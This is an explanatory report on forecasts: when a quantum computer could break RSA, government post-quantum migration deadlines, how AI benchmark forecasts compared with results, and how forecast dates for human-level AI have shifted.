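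With only 26 respondents, a few small changes of opinion can move the average a lot. If one expert switches from "unlikely" to "neither likely nor unlikely", the optimistic average rises by a point and a half, though the expert may only have gone from 29% to 31%. Six such switches would produce all nine points that the passage of time doesn't explain. The shift in 2025 is probably real, since 13 of 26 experts gave about even odds or better within ten years, against 10 of 32 the year before, but its size is much less certain.

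The survey's question also leaves out some machines that would matter. Gidney's 2025 design would need about five days to break RSA-2048, so a machine built to it would not meet the 24-hour limit. In 2021 Mosca and Piani asked whether allowing a month would change people's answers. Some experts said they would raise their odds for the earlier periods. Daniel Gottesman of the University of Maryland thought it made little difference, because a machine that took a month would soon lead to one that took a day. The question also doesn't cover elliptic-curve encryption, which a smaller machine could break. Ivezic argues that organisations relying on it may underestimate their risk if they plan around dates for RSA.

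Several of the people involved have a stake in the result. Mosca is chief executive of evolutionQ, which sells services for moving to quantum-safe encryption, an interest declared in the 2024 report. Some respondents have joined or founded quantum companies. Ivezic criticises the 2025 sample because it included nobody based in China and relatively few people from the companies building these machines. He also has an interest, since he runs a consultancy and promotes a rival way of tracking progress, based on measured hardware capabilities. But he makes a good point about timing. The 2025 survey closed before researchers published the estimates of under 100,000 qubits for RSA-2048 and about 10,000 atoms for elliptic curves, so the experts could not take them into account.

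### The experiments that changed minds

Ivezic's account of the 2025 survey lists the results that respondents found most persuasive. Some were calculations, including Gidney's design with under a million qubits. The leading experiment used Google's Willow processor. A larger surface-code patch should protect its logical qubit better than a smaller one, unless the physical qubits are so noisy that the extra ones introduce more errors than the code can remove. Google's team tested patches of two sizes, and the logical qubit in the larger one survived more than twice as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. This was a memory test, in which the team stored a logical qubit and kept correcting it, and is far from running Shor's algorithm on a thousand of them.

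The other milestone concerns two-qubit gates, the operations that make one qubit's state depend on another's. Their fidelity measures how close they come to perfect operation, and above 99.9% they fail less than about once in a thousand times. Aaronson wrote in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, at the end of 2025, that several kinds of hardware had passed that mark. The best laboratories have therefore reached the error rate that Gidney's designs assume for this one operation, though only on small machines.

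### Aaronson, Valsorda and Bernstein on dates

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is often asked why he used to say that large quantum computers were not imminent and now says they may be. This can happen without a change in forecast, since a machine that was twenty years away in 2015 should be about ten years away in 2025. Aaronson writes that his views have not changed dramatically and that he still does not know how many years it will take. But hardware met or exceeded his expectations in 2025, and he now takes more seriously the companies whose roadmaps point to 2028 or 2029.

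In April 2026 Aaronson went further, reporting in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction were telling him that a code-breaking machine ought to be possible by around 2029. He does not name them. He trusts their judgement more than his own, but he added that they might be too optimistic and that he is "not a timing guy". He passed on their date as a reason to replace vulnerable encryption now.

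Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, also changed his position that month. He had been drafting an article arguing that the industry still had time to redesign its systems to accommodate quantum-resistant digital signatures, which are much larger than current ones. In *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) says that article was wrong and argues for adopting the available replacements immediately. He says he does not understand all the physics, but he argues that engineers who protect other people's data should act unless they are sure that no code-breaking quantum computer will exist in 2030. He does not see how a non-expert could be sure of that when credible experts are warning of one. He would reach the same conclusion even if the most likely outcome were that no such machine is built in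 his lifetime. His change of position therefore shows that he now considers the risk high enough to act on, but we can infer very little from it about his median date.

These warnings overlap a good deal. Valsorda relies on Google's security staff and on Aaronson, and Aaronson relies on hardware specialists he does not name. All three warnings may therefore come from much the same group of people, and an error by that group would make all three wrong.

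The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) recalls that his 2023 slides for the US Federal Reserve gave a 50% chance of a secret quantum computer breaking RSA-2048 by 2029 and a 50% chance of a public one doing so by 2032. Experts surveyed that year gave much lower odds, averaging at most 31% for the next ten years. He also called it a common mistake in the slides to ignore advances in algorithms. Algorithms improved sharply in 2025, which supports his reasoning, but his dates are still in the future.

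### People who expect a much later date, or none

Some researchers doubt that a code-breaking quantum computer will ever exist. The mathematician Gil Kalai questions whether quantum computers can be scaled up. Aaronson writes that with every experiment he has wondered less whether Kalai might be right, and that he now hardly wonders at all. The computer scientist Leonid Levin told Aaronson in April 2026 that he still considers quantum computing a hoax.

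Someone who gives "never" more than a 50% chance has no median date, so a list of experts' dates leaves out the strongest sceptics. Mosca and Piani avoid this by averaging probabilities, but they survey leading quantum computing researchers, and people who think the field is hopeless tend not to work in it. Even so, in 2024 four of the 32 respondents gave less than a 70% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within 30 years. One respondent would not go above 50% for any period, reasoning that in 20 to 25 years researchers will either have built the machine or have found out what prevents it.

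Others forecast from hardware trends. In 2020, Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel extrapolated past progress in superconducting quantum computers and arrived at later dates than the experts surveyed in 2019. Mosca and Piani object that the field is too young for its trends to be reliable, which is a fair objection to any forecast made this way, whether it predicts an early or a late date.

Gidney, whose work greatly reduced the estimates, is cautious about the experiments. Commenting on Aaronson's December post, he pointed out that the data could still contain a new, undetected kind of error. Google's researchers had once found rare bursts of errors, which they attributed to high-energy events such as cosmic rays. The bursts kept the error rate in a simple kind of memory test from falling below about one in a million, until a change to the chip's design lowered that floor to about one in ten billion.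 In the surface-code experiments on the same kind of hardware, however, ordinary errors occur about once in a thousand rounds, so even the original floor would have been very hard to see. Gidney's RSA-2048 design needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, so an unexpected error once in a million operations would ruin the computation.

Gidney will declare victory over Kalai and the other sceptics when a basic logical operation fails only about once in a trillion tries, because unexpected failures would then be obvious. He puts the chance that some group will reach this before 2030 at more than 90%. The forecast is about a component, not Q-Day, but it can be checked because it includes an error rate, a deadline and a probability.

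### Why 2029 is a deadline

Google's deadline for replacing its vulnerable encryption is also 2029. Valsorda attributes it to Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg of Google, and notes that nobody had set such an early deadline before. A migration deadline has to allow for the machine arriving early, so this one doesn't imply that Google expects Q-Day in 2029. In the 2024 survey, the experts' average probability of a code-breaking machine within five years, by 2029, was 5% on the pessimistic reading and 14% on the optimistic one. A company that accepted the 5% and put its median date in the 2040s could still sensibly decide to finish migrating by 2029.

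Attackers can also copy encrypted messages today and read them after Q-Day. Anything that must stay secret for ten years therefore needs new encryption ten years before the machine exists. Mosca has expressed this argument as an inequality.

Government deadlines vary by several years. In the United States, a 2022 presidential memorandum set a national goal of ending the use of vulnerable encryption by 2035, according to Stern's (2026) slides on the National Security Agency's transition rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for civilian agencies, planned to discourage the weaker vulnerable methods, including RSA-2048, from 2031 and to disallow the stronger ones after 2035, according to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that a 2026 executive order moved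 the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* requires all the department's systems to support quantum-resistant encryption by the end of 2030 or be retired, and to use it by the end of 2031.

Canada wants its high-priority federal systems migrated by the end of 2031, and the European Commission has set the end of 2030 for critical infrastructure, according to Ivezic. Britain gives large organisations until 2035, with a plan in place by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. These governments can all read the same papers and surveys, so the five-year spread in their deadlines probably has more to do with how long they think the work will take and how much risk they accept than with disagreement about Q-Day.

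### The NSA's advice of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the encryption rules for America's most sensitive government systems, urged their operators to speed up the change immediately. The agency gave no new date for Q-Day. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten* reports that the agency cited discoveries by AI companies and possible advances in quantum computing as a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

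Two days earlier, the AI company Anthropic had published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new quantum-resistant standards. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard as used today. The NSA did not name the companies it had in mind, so it is unclear how much this work prompted the advice. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, told Fortune that stopping the migration would leave companies on older methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break.

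The NSA advises operators to list where they use vulnerable encryption, write quantum-resistant requirements into new contracts, and start with the signatures that prove a device's built-in software is genuine, because these may be impossible to change after purchase. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, a requirement the agency set before the December announcement.

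### When anyone can score these forecasts

No code-breaking quantum computer is publicly known and none of the median dates has passed, so the forecasts of Q-Day are all unresolved. A few of the surveys' shorter forecast periods have ended or are about to. In 2021, 36 of the 46 experts put the chance of such a machine within five years, by 2026, at less than 5%. They expected no machine by now, so its absence does not help show whether Q-Day will come in 2032 or 2045.

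Gidney's forecast about logical errors can be checked at the end of 2029, when the ten-year window of the first Global Risk Institute survey also ends. Bernstein's date for a public machine is 2032. His forecast for a secret one may never be resolved, because whoever builds it would have good reason to hide it.

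## How did forecasts of AI test scores and competitions turn out?

Forecasts of AI test scores can usually be checked within a year or two, so the outcomes of far more of them are known than of Q-Day forecasts. They have been too low more often than too high, and the low ones missed by more. The largest miss came in 2022. Since then forecasters have done well on some tests and badly on others.

### Steinhardt's contests on MATH and MMLU

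In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accuracy, and the prizes averaged about $80 a person for each benchmark. The forecasters gave central estimates and 90% intervals.

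Two of the four benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students, and the system has to produce the answers itself. Computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, from high-school to professional level, and random guessing scores about 25%. In 2021 the best AI scores were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU.

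The Hypermind forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, they thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. They had expected 52% in 2025, so the score came about three years ahead of their central estimate. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%, also outside their 90% interval.

The other two benchmarks test vision, and the forecasts for them were much more accurate. On Something Something v2, a test of recognising what happens in short videos, the forecast was 73.0% and the result was 75.3%. On a version of CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system, the result was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

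Google's Minerva model raised the record on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts fell due. The forecast was 12.7%, which would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. The forecasters would still have underestimated progress, because they expected only 21% in 2023, less than half of what Minerva had already reached.

Steinhardt also considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval people could enter, which hurt some of the forecasts. But he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026 with no such limit. They had thought it about 75% likely that the best score in 2026 would still be lower than the one actually reached in 2022.

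### Who did best in 2023

Steinhardt recorded his forecasts for 2023 in July 2022, a few weeks after Minerva. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) compares them with those of four other groups. The best scores by the deadline were 69.6% on MATH, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics, and 86.4% on MMLU, from GPT-4 itself. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, near the middle of the range he expected. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were similar, and he judged them slightly better than his own.

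Hypermind's forecasters did worst. In July 2022 their median forecast for the MMLU score was 72.5%. The actual score was 86.4%, far outside their forecast range. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing systems would already give 74.2%. The forecasters did better on MATH, where the result fell inside their fairly narrow interval.

He ranked the AI experts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament third and its superforecasters fourth. These two rankings were provisional because he was writing in 2023 and the tournament had asked about 2024, so he used the Metaculus crowd's updated forecast in place of the unknown result. The crowd saw a 50% chance that MMLU scores would beat the superforecasters' 95th percentile, a level the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance of being passed. It saw a 30% chance that scores would beat the experts'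 95th percentile. This method favours forecasters who agree with Metaculus, but the two groups ranked in the same order once the actual results came in.

The crowd also guessed too high. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3% for June 2023, presumably from nearer the deadline, with three-quarters of the probability above 70.7%. The result was 69.6%, a little lower than most of the crowd expected. A year earlier, nearly everyone had guessed far too low.

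### The tournament of 2022

Minerva appeared during the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only five points above the score Minerva had just reached. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning against guessing too low again.

The institute has since scored the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI, including one on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages of text. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

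| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts look worse together than they do individually. Events with a 25% chance happen often, and the experts gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance. But if the four outcomes had been independent, the experts' probability for all of them would have been about one in 500, and the superforecasters' about one in 30,000. The joint probabilities implied by their views were considerably higher, because better language models helped with all four. Both groups underestimated these models, the superforecasters by a wide margin.

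The superforecasters did well enough on the other questions to catch up with the experts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that their accuracy over all the questions was nearly identical to that of experts answering within their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

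Two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other continuing the current trend, did as well as the individual forecasters. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. If technology in general had been advancing faster than expected, the no-change rule should have done badly.

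Both groups greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which were too high by factors of about 30 and 60, larger proportional errors than any on AI test scores. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

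### A survey that mostly hit

Epoch AI scored the 2025 forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey by AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI. Their forecasts were close for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified but far off for Cybench. The survey also covered RE-Bench and OSWorld. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1. The median forecast was 1.1 and the best result was 1.13. OSWorld consists of simple tasks on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

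The close forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Some people answered before OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the reported record from 2% to about 24%. Their median was around 30% below the final result, while the median after the announcement was around 10% above it. Epoch AI thinks forecasters reacted slightly too strongly to one impressive result. Its own writer had argued that 75% was a reasonable forecast, which was much further off.

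Some participants also gave 80% intervals, and these shares of them contained the result:

| Question | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Public concern about technology | 73.0% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | 57.7% |

Over the five benchmarks the average is about 81%, which is almost exactly right. Five benchmarks are few, and each row is a single event that everyone forecast, so one unusual result can move a whole row. But the table shows that these forecasters weren't routinely overconfident about test scores, though they were about revenue, which was nearly double their median forecast.

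Forecasters in the survey also predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models by the end of the year. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act on their own would do the same. Both happened. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that the rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

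Public concern, by contrast, rose less than forecast. The median forecaster expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached 0.625%. Many of the forecasters were very worried about AI and expected the public to share that worry sooner than it did.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing group of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems that changes every quarter. The median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

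OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. AI had reached the level expected for 2030 about five years early. Later sets of problems might be harder and the scores on them lower, but the forecast was still too low, because it was for the best score, which can no longer be less than 33%.

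A reader's comment under the institute's post makes the jump look smaller. The hard set had 15 problems, each worth nearly seven points, so the 14% forecast meant about two problems solved. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the combined total by two. The panel's question was about the best single system, so the forecast was still too low, but the miss came to three problems.

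In the spring 2026 wave, forecasters predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year on software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

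The horizon had doubled in the first three weeks of a period of more than eight months, and the public's forecast was already too low. The May figure was still 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters', but with seven months left, both were probably too low as well.

Knowing the measure well does not seem to be enough to forecast it accurately. Planned Obsolescence, whose writer now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. The following month, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called the software forecasts much too conservative. The writer later thought the forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026 had failed too, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).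 Both judgements came before the year had ended, and forecasters have more reason to write about a forecast that has just failed than about one that is still on track.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems also compete with people at forecasting. In 2025 Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, said it would take 10 to 15 years for AI to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* cites this disagreement before reporting new results from ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI systems on real-world questions. In October 2025 the best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

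In the panel's February 2026 wave, the superforecasters' median date for being overtaken by AI was 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). By July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched them. One of these, built by a developer called Cassi, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which no AI system had done before.

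In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, disputes the comparison. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the machines keep improving and answer new questions. The institute has to adjust statistically for the difference in questions, and the adjustment becomes less reliable as the gap in time grows. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but the objection is sound, because matching two-year-old scores doesn't show that the machines would beat people forecasting today.

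Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professionals and AI programs the same questions at the same time. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In the latest comparison, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, they still look stronger, with the top four places and six of the top ten.

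Metaculus' projection therefore looks about right or slightly late, while Silver's looks much too long. Cowen's is hard to call wrong on either measure. Only a significant win over professionals on live questions would settle it, and nobody has reported one.

### Counting errors in both directions

The table collects the test-score forecasts that have both a published median and a result.

| Forecasters | Benchmark and date | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
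|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Altered CIFAR-10 pictures, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 points too low |
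| Metaculus | MATH, June 2023 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 6.7 points too high |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
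| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | at least 19 points too low |

Six of the twelve forecasts were too low by ten points or more, three were too high by four to seven points, and three were about right. With so few cases, the counts only suggest that forecasts tend to be too low, but the underestimates were clearly larger than the overestimates.

The table is not a random sample. It leaves out the good MMLU forecasts for 2023 by Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd, because Steinhardt published the percentiles but not the medians. With those included, the record for 2023 looks fairly balanced. Two of the MMLU forecasts in the table come from the same website, and nearly all of the large misses have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected.

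Forecasts of skills that no benchmark measures show a similar split. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones, such as beating the best humans at the video game StarCraft. The blog Planned Obsolescence judges their answers reasonably well calibrated. Game-playing and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming advanced faster. Forecasts from the same survey in mid-2022 were less accurate. The experts expected AI to take years to be able to write a high-school history essay, but according to the blog, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

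### Whether a score is a fair measure of progress

A forecast can be wrong about a test score but right about the underlying ability, or the reverse, and contest rules are one reason. The OpenAI paper behind the 69.6% MATH result also described a method that did about 10% better, but that method used training data the contest did not allow. If the rules had allowed that data, the Metaculus median of 76.3% would have been about right or too low instead of too high.

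Calculators caused a similar dispute. Soon after the 2023 deadline, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run programs. One commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that this shouldn't count, because a program can try a thousand answers where a student must find an argument, and because the people who set the human scores had no calculators. Another replied that the Metaculus question had no rule against it. It makes sense to count tools when forecasting what AI can do for its users, but not when forecasting how well it reasons. In October 2025, nearly two months after the scheduled date, Metaculus still listed the question as waiting for an answer.

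The tests also change. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. Epoch AI first recorded the year-end result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 points to 12.6. On FrontierMath, the forecasters started from OpenAI's figure of about 25% for o3, while Epoch AI measured the same model at 18.7% at most and used its own measurements for the final result. The forecast of 40% was close to that result, but the forecasters' starting figure and the result came from different measurements.

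Missing measurements lower the recorded results. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had published scores for two other leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. If one of them was better, the forecast was too low by more than the table shows. Small tests also raise record scores, because the record is the best score any system gets, and on a test with 15 problems a lucky run adds several points. Forecasters who estimate how good a typical top system will be, without allowing for this luck, will guess low even if their view of the technology is correct.

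Leaks matter most for the claim that progress is fast, because a model trained on test questions or their answers can score well without having the skill. Sarma and colleagues say researchers have documented this contamination across widely used sets of tests, and they recommend keeping some questions secret and regularly writing new ones. FrontierMath has a related weakness because its answers are checkable numbers or formulas, which a system can sometimes guess from an informal argument without solving the problem. Both faults make abilities seem to arrive earlier than they do.

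Leaks cannot explain every early result, however. The olympiad sets new problems each year, so no model could have seen the 2025 paper, and forecasters were further off on it than on MATH or MMLU. Metaculus' questions concern events that haven't happened yet, and the programs have nearly caught up with the professionals on those too. LiveCodeBench Pro is only partly protected against leaks, because it changes its problems each quarter but anyone can see the published sets.

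Even an accurate score on a good test may be a poor guide to practical use. RE-Bench sets one well-defined problem at a time and gives quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and less reliable about consequences. Someone who knew all five test scores in advance would still have had to guess the companies' revenue and the level of public concern.

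## Have forecast dates for human-level AI moved steadily earlier?

Most forecast dates for human-level AI are much earlier than they were in 2020, but they didn't move steadily, and the main groups of forecasters changed theirs at different times. Unlike forecasts of test scores, these forecasts are for years or decades ahead. None of the dates has arrived, so we can't yet check the forecasts' accuracy, only how they have changed.

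### Four surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has the longest series of surveys. It has asked AI researchers four times when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately when machines could fully automate all occupations.

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | All occupations |
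|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | about 740 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The newest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only two years earlier in the first six years, then twelve years earlier in little more than one year, and another five in the 14 months after that. The 2022 survey closed about three months before ChatGPT came out, so the twelve-year shift covers the period when most people first used a capable language model.

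The forecast dates for all occupations moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, and have since moved 66 years earlier. The dates in the other series have moved earlier in every survey, though only slightly between 2016 and 2022. Katja Grace, who ran the first survey, described the two questions as different ways of asking the same thing. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' researchers still can't fully explain why the answers are so far apart.

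The respondents also changed. The first two surveys went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and only 45 people answered both. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at any of six venues. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers think the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. According to Sarma and colleagues, some leaders of those companies expect human-level AI within one to four years, so the survey's forecast date might have been earlier if more of the companies' staff had answered.

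AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical from one survey to the next. A 2019 follow-up by other researchers changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the follow-up's data as not comparable. Respondents gave the 2042 date in December 2024, seven months before the olympiad medal, so it can't show how researchers have reacted to anything since.

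### How the 32 milestones of 2016 fared

In 2016 Grace also asked experts about 32 narrower milestones, and the forecast dates for some of these have passed. The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded them in mid-2023 and found it hard to call the overall forecasts anything other than "just right". AI had reached six milestones before the experts' median date and five within a year of it. It had not reached another six whose median date had come. The experts were right to the year about poker (2019) and high-school history essays (2023). Only one result fell outside their 90% interval. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which the experts had been 90% sure it would do by then.

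The two groups of six balance each other, but they differ in how far off the experts thought they were. All six early milestones, which include transcribing speech, writing simple programs and answering open-ended questions, had a median date of 2026, ten years after the survey. Each came four or five years ahead of that date. The experts expected 11 milestones by 2023, and none of those came early. AI reached two on time and three up to a year late, and did not reach the other six. The experts of 2016 were therefore too hopeful about milestones they thought were close and too cautious about some they put a decade away.

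Alexander took back most of his praise in the same essay, after looking at the 2022 survey. By mid-2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the dates the new respondents had given. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every median date in the survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late by then.

Alexander has better evidence than the count. Eight of the nine milestones fell outside the 90% intervals, and some had happened before the survey began. Pluribus, a poker program, had beaten top professionals in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents put that milestone at 2027. Alexander considered whether seeing something on the list that had already happened had confused them, so he also checked five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed. The respondents had put those five between four and ten years away. They also predicted the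 order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order and the actual one.

The forecast date for the typical milestone was three years later in the second survey than in the first, but the dates for a few of the hardest milestones were earlier. The date for matching the best students in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for proving theorems good enough for a top journal moved from 2066 to 2037. The 2025 olympiad medal makes 2051 look far too late for the Putnam, although the two contests differ.

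The 2023 survey added milestones with forecast dates that are still ahead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that people can't tell from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help.

### Metaculus moved early and then stopped

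The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. It has hardly changed since, and on 26 July 2026 it stood at October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The forecast for a "weakly general" system moved later over the same period, from 2027 to August 2028.

The weaker question requires a single system to interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The stronger one requires a system to build a Lego model, get through a programming interview and answer questions in any field as well as an expert. Both also require the system to explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. Neither requires a machine to do every task better than people. Alexander noted in 2023 that the two forecast dates had moved more or less together, which suggested that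 they followed general progress rather than particular skills. Since then one has gradually moved earlier and the other has moved later. The details of each question may now matter more, since neither resolves until one system can do the slowest item on its list.

The earlier moves were not steady either. The forecast for the weaker question began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. By Alexander's account, forecasters then added back about 15 years for no clear reason before going lower than before. If the stronger question's forecast rose too, the 2049 forecast from 2021, where *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed* starts its series, is close to the top of that rebound. A series starting in 2020 would show a smaller and bumpier fall.

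Most of the final drop came around April 2022, when Google published a paper on its language model PaLM. PaLM used the same basic methods as GPT-3 with much more computing power, and it kept improving roughly as earlier research had projected. One forecaster commented that Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically. Another, among the site's top 100, thought the crowd's forecast had been far from the field's views before the change and perhaps still was. ChatGPT and GPT-4 later moved the date very little.

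AI Impacts surveyed researchers from June to August 2022, just after Metaculus forecasters had moved their date closer, and the researchers still answered 2059. They chose an earlier date only after ChatGPT came out. The two groups did not respond to the same evidence at the same time, and their forecasts changed about a year apart.
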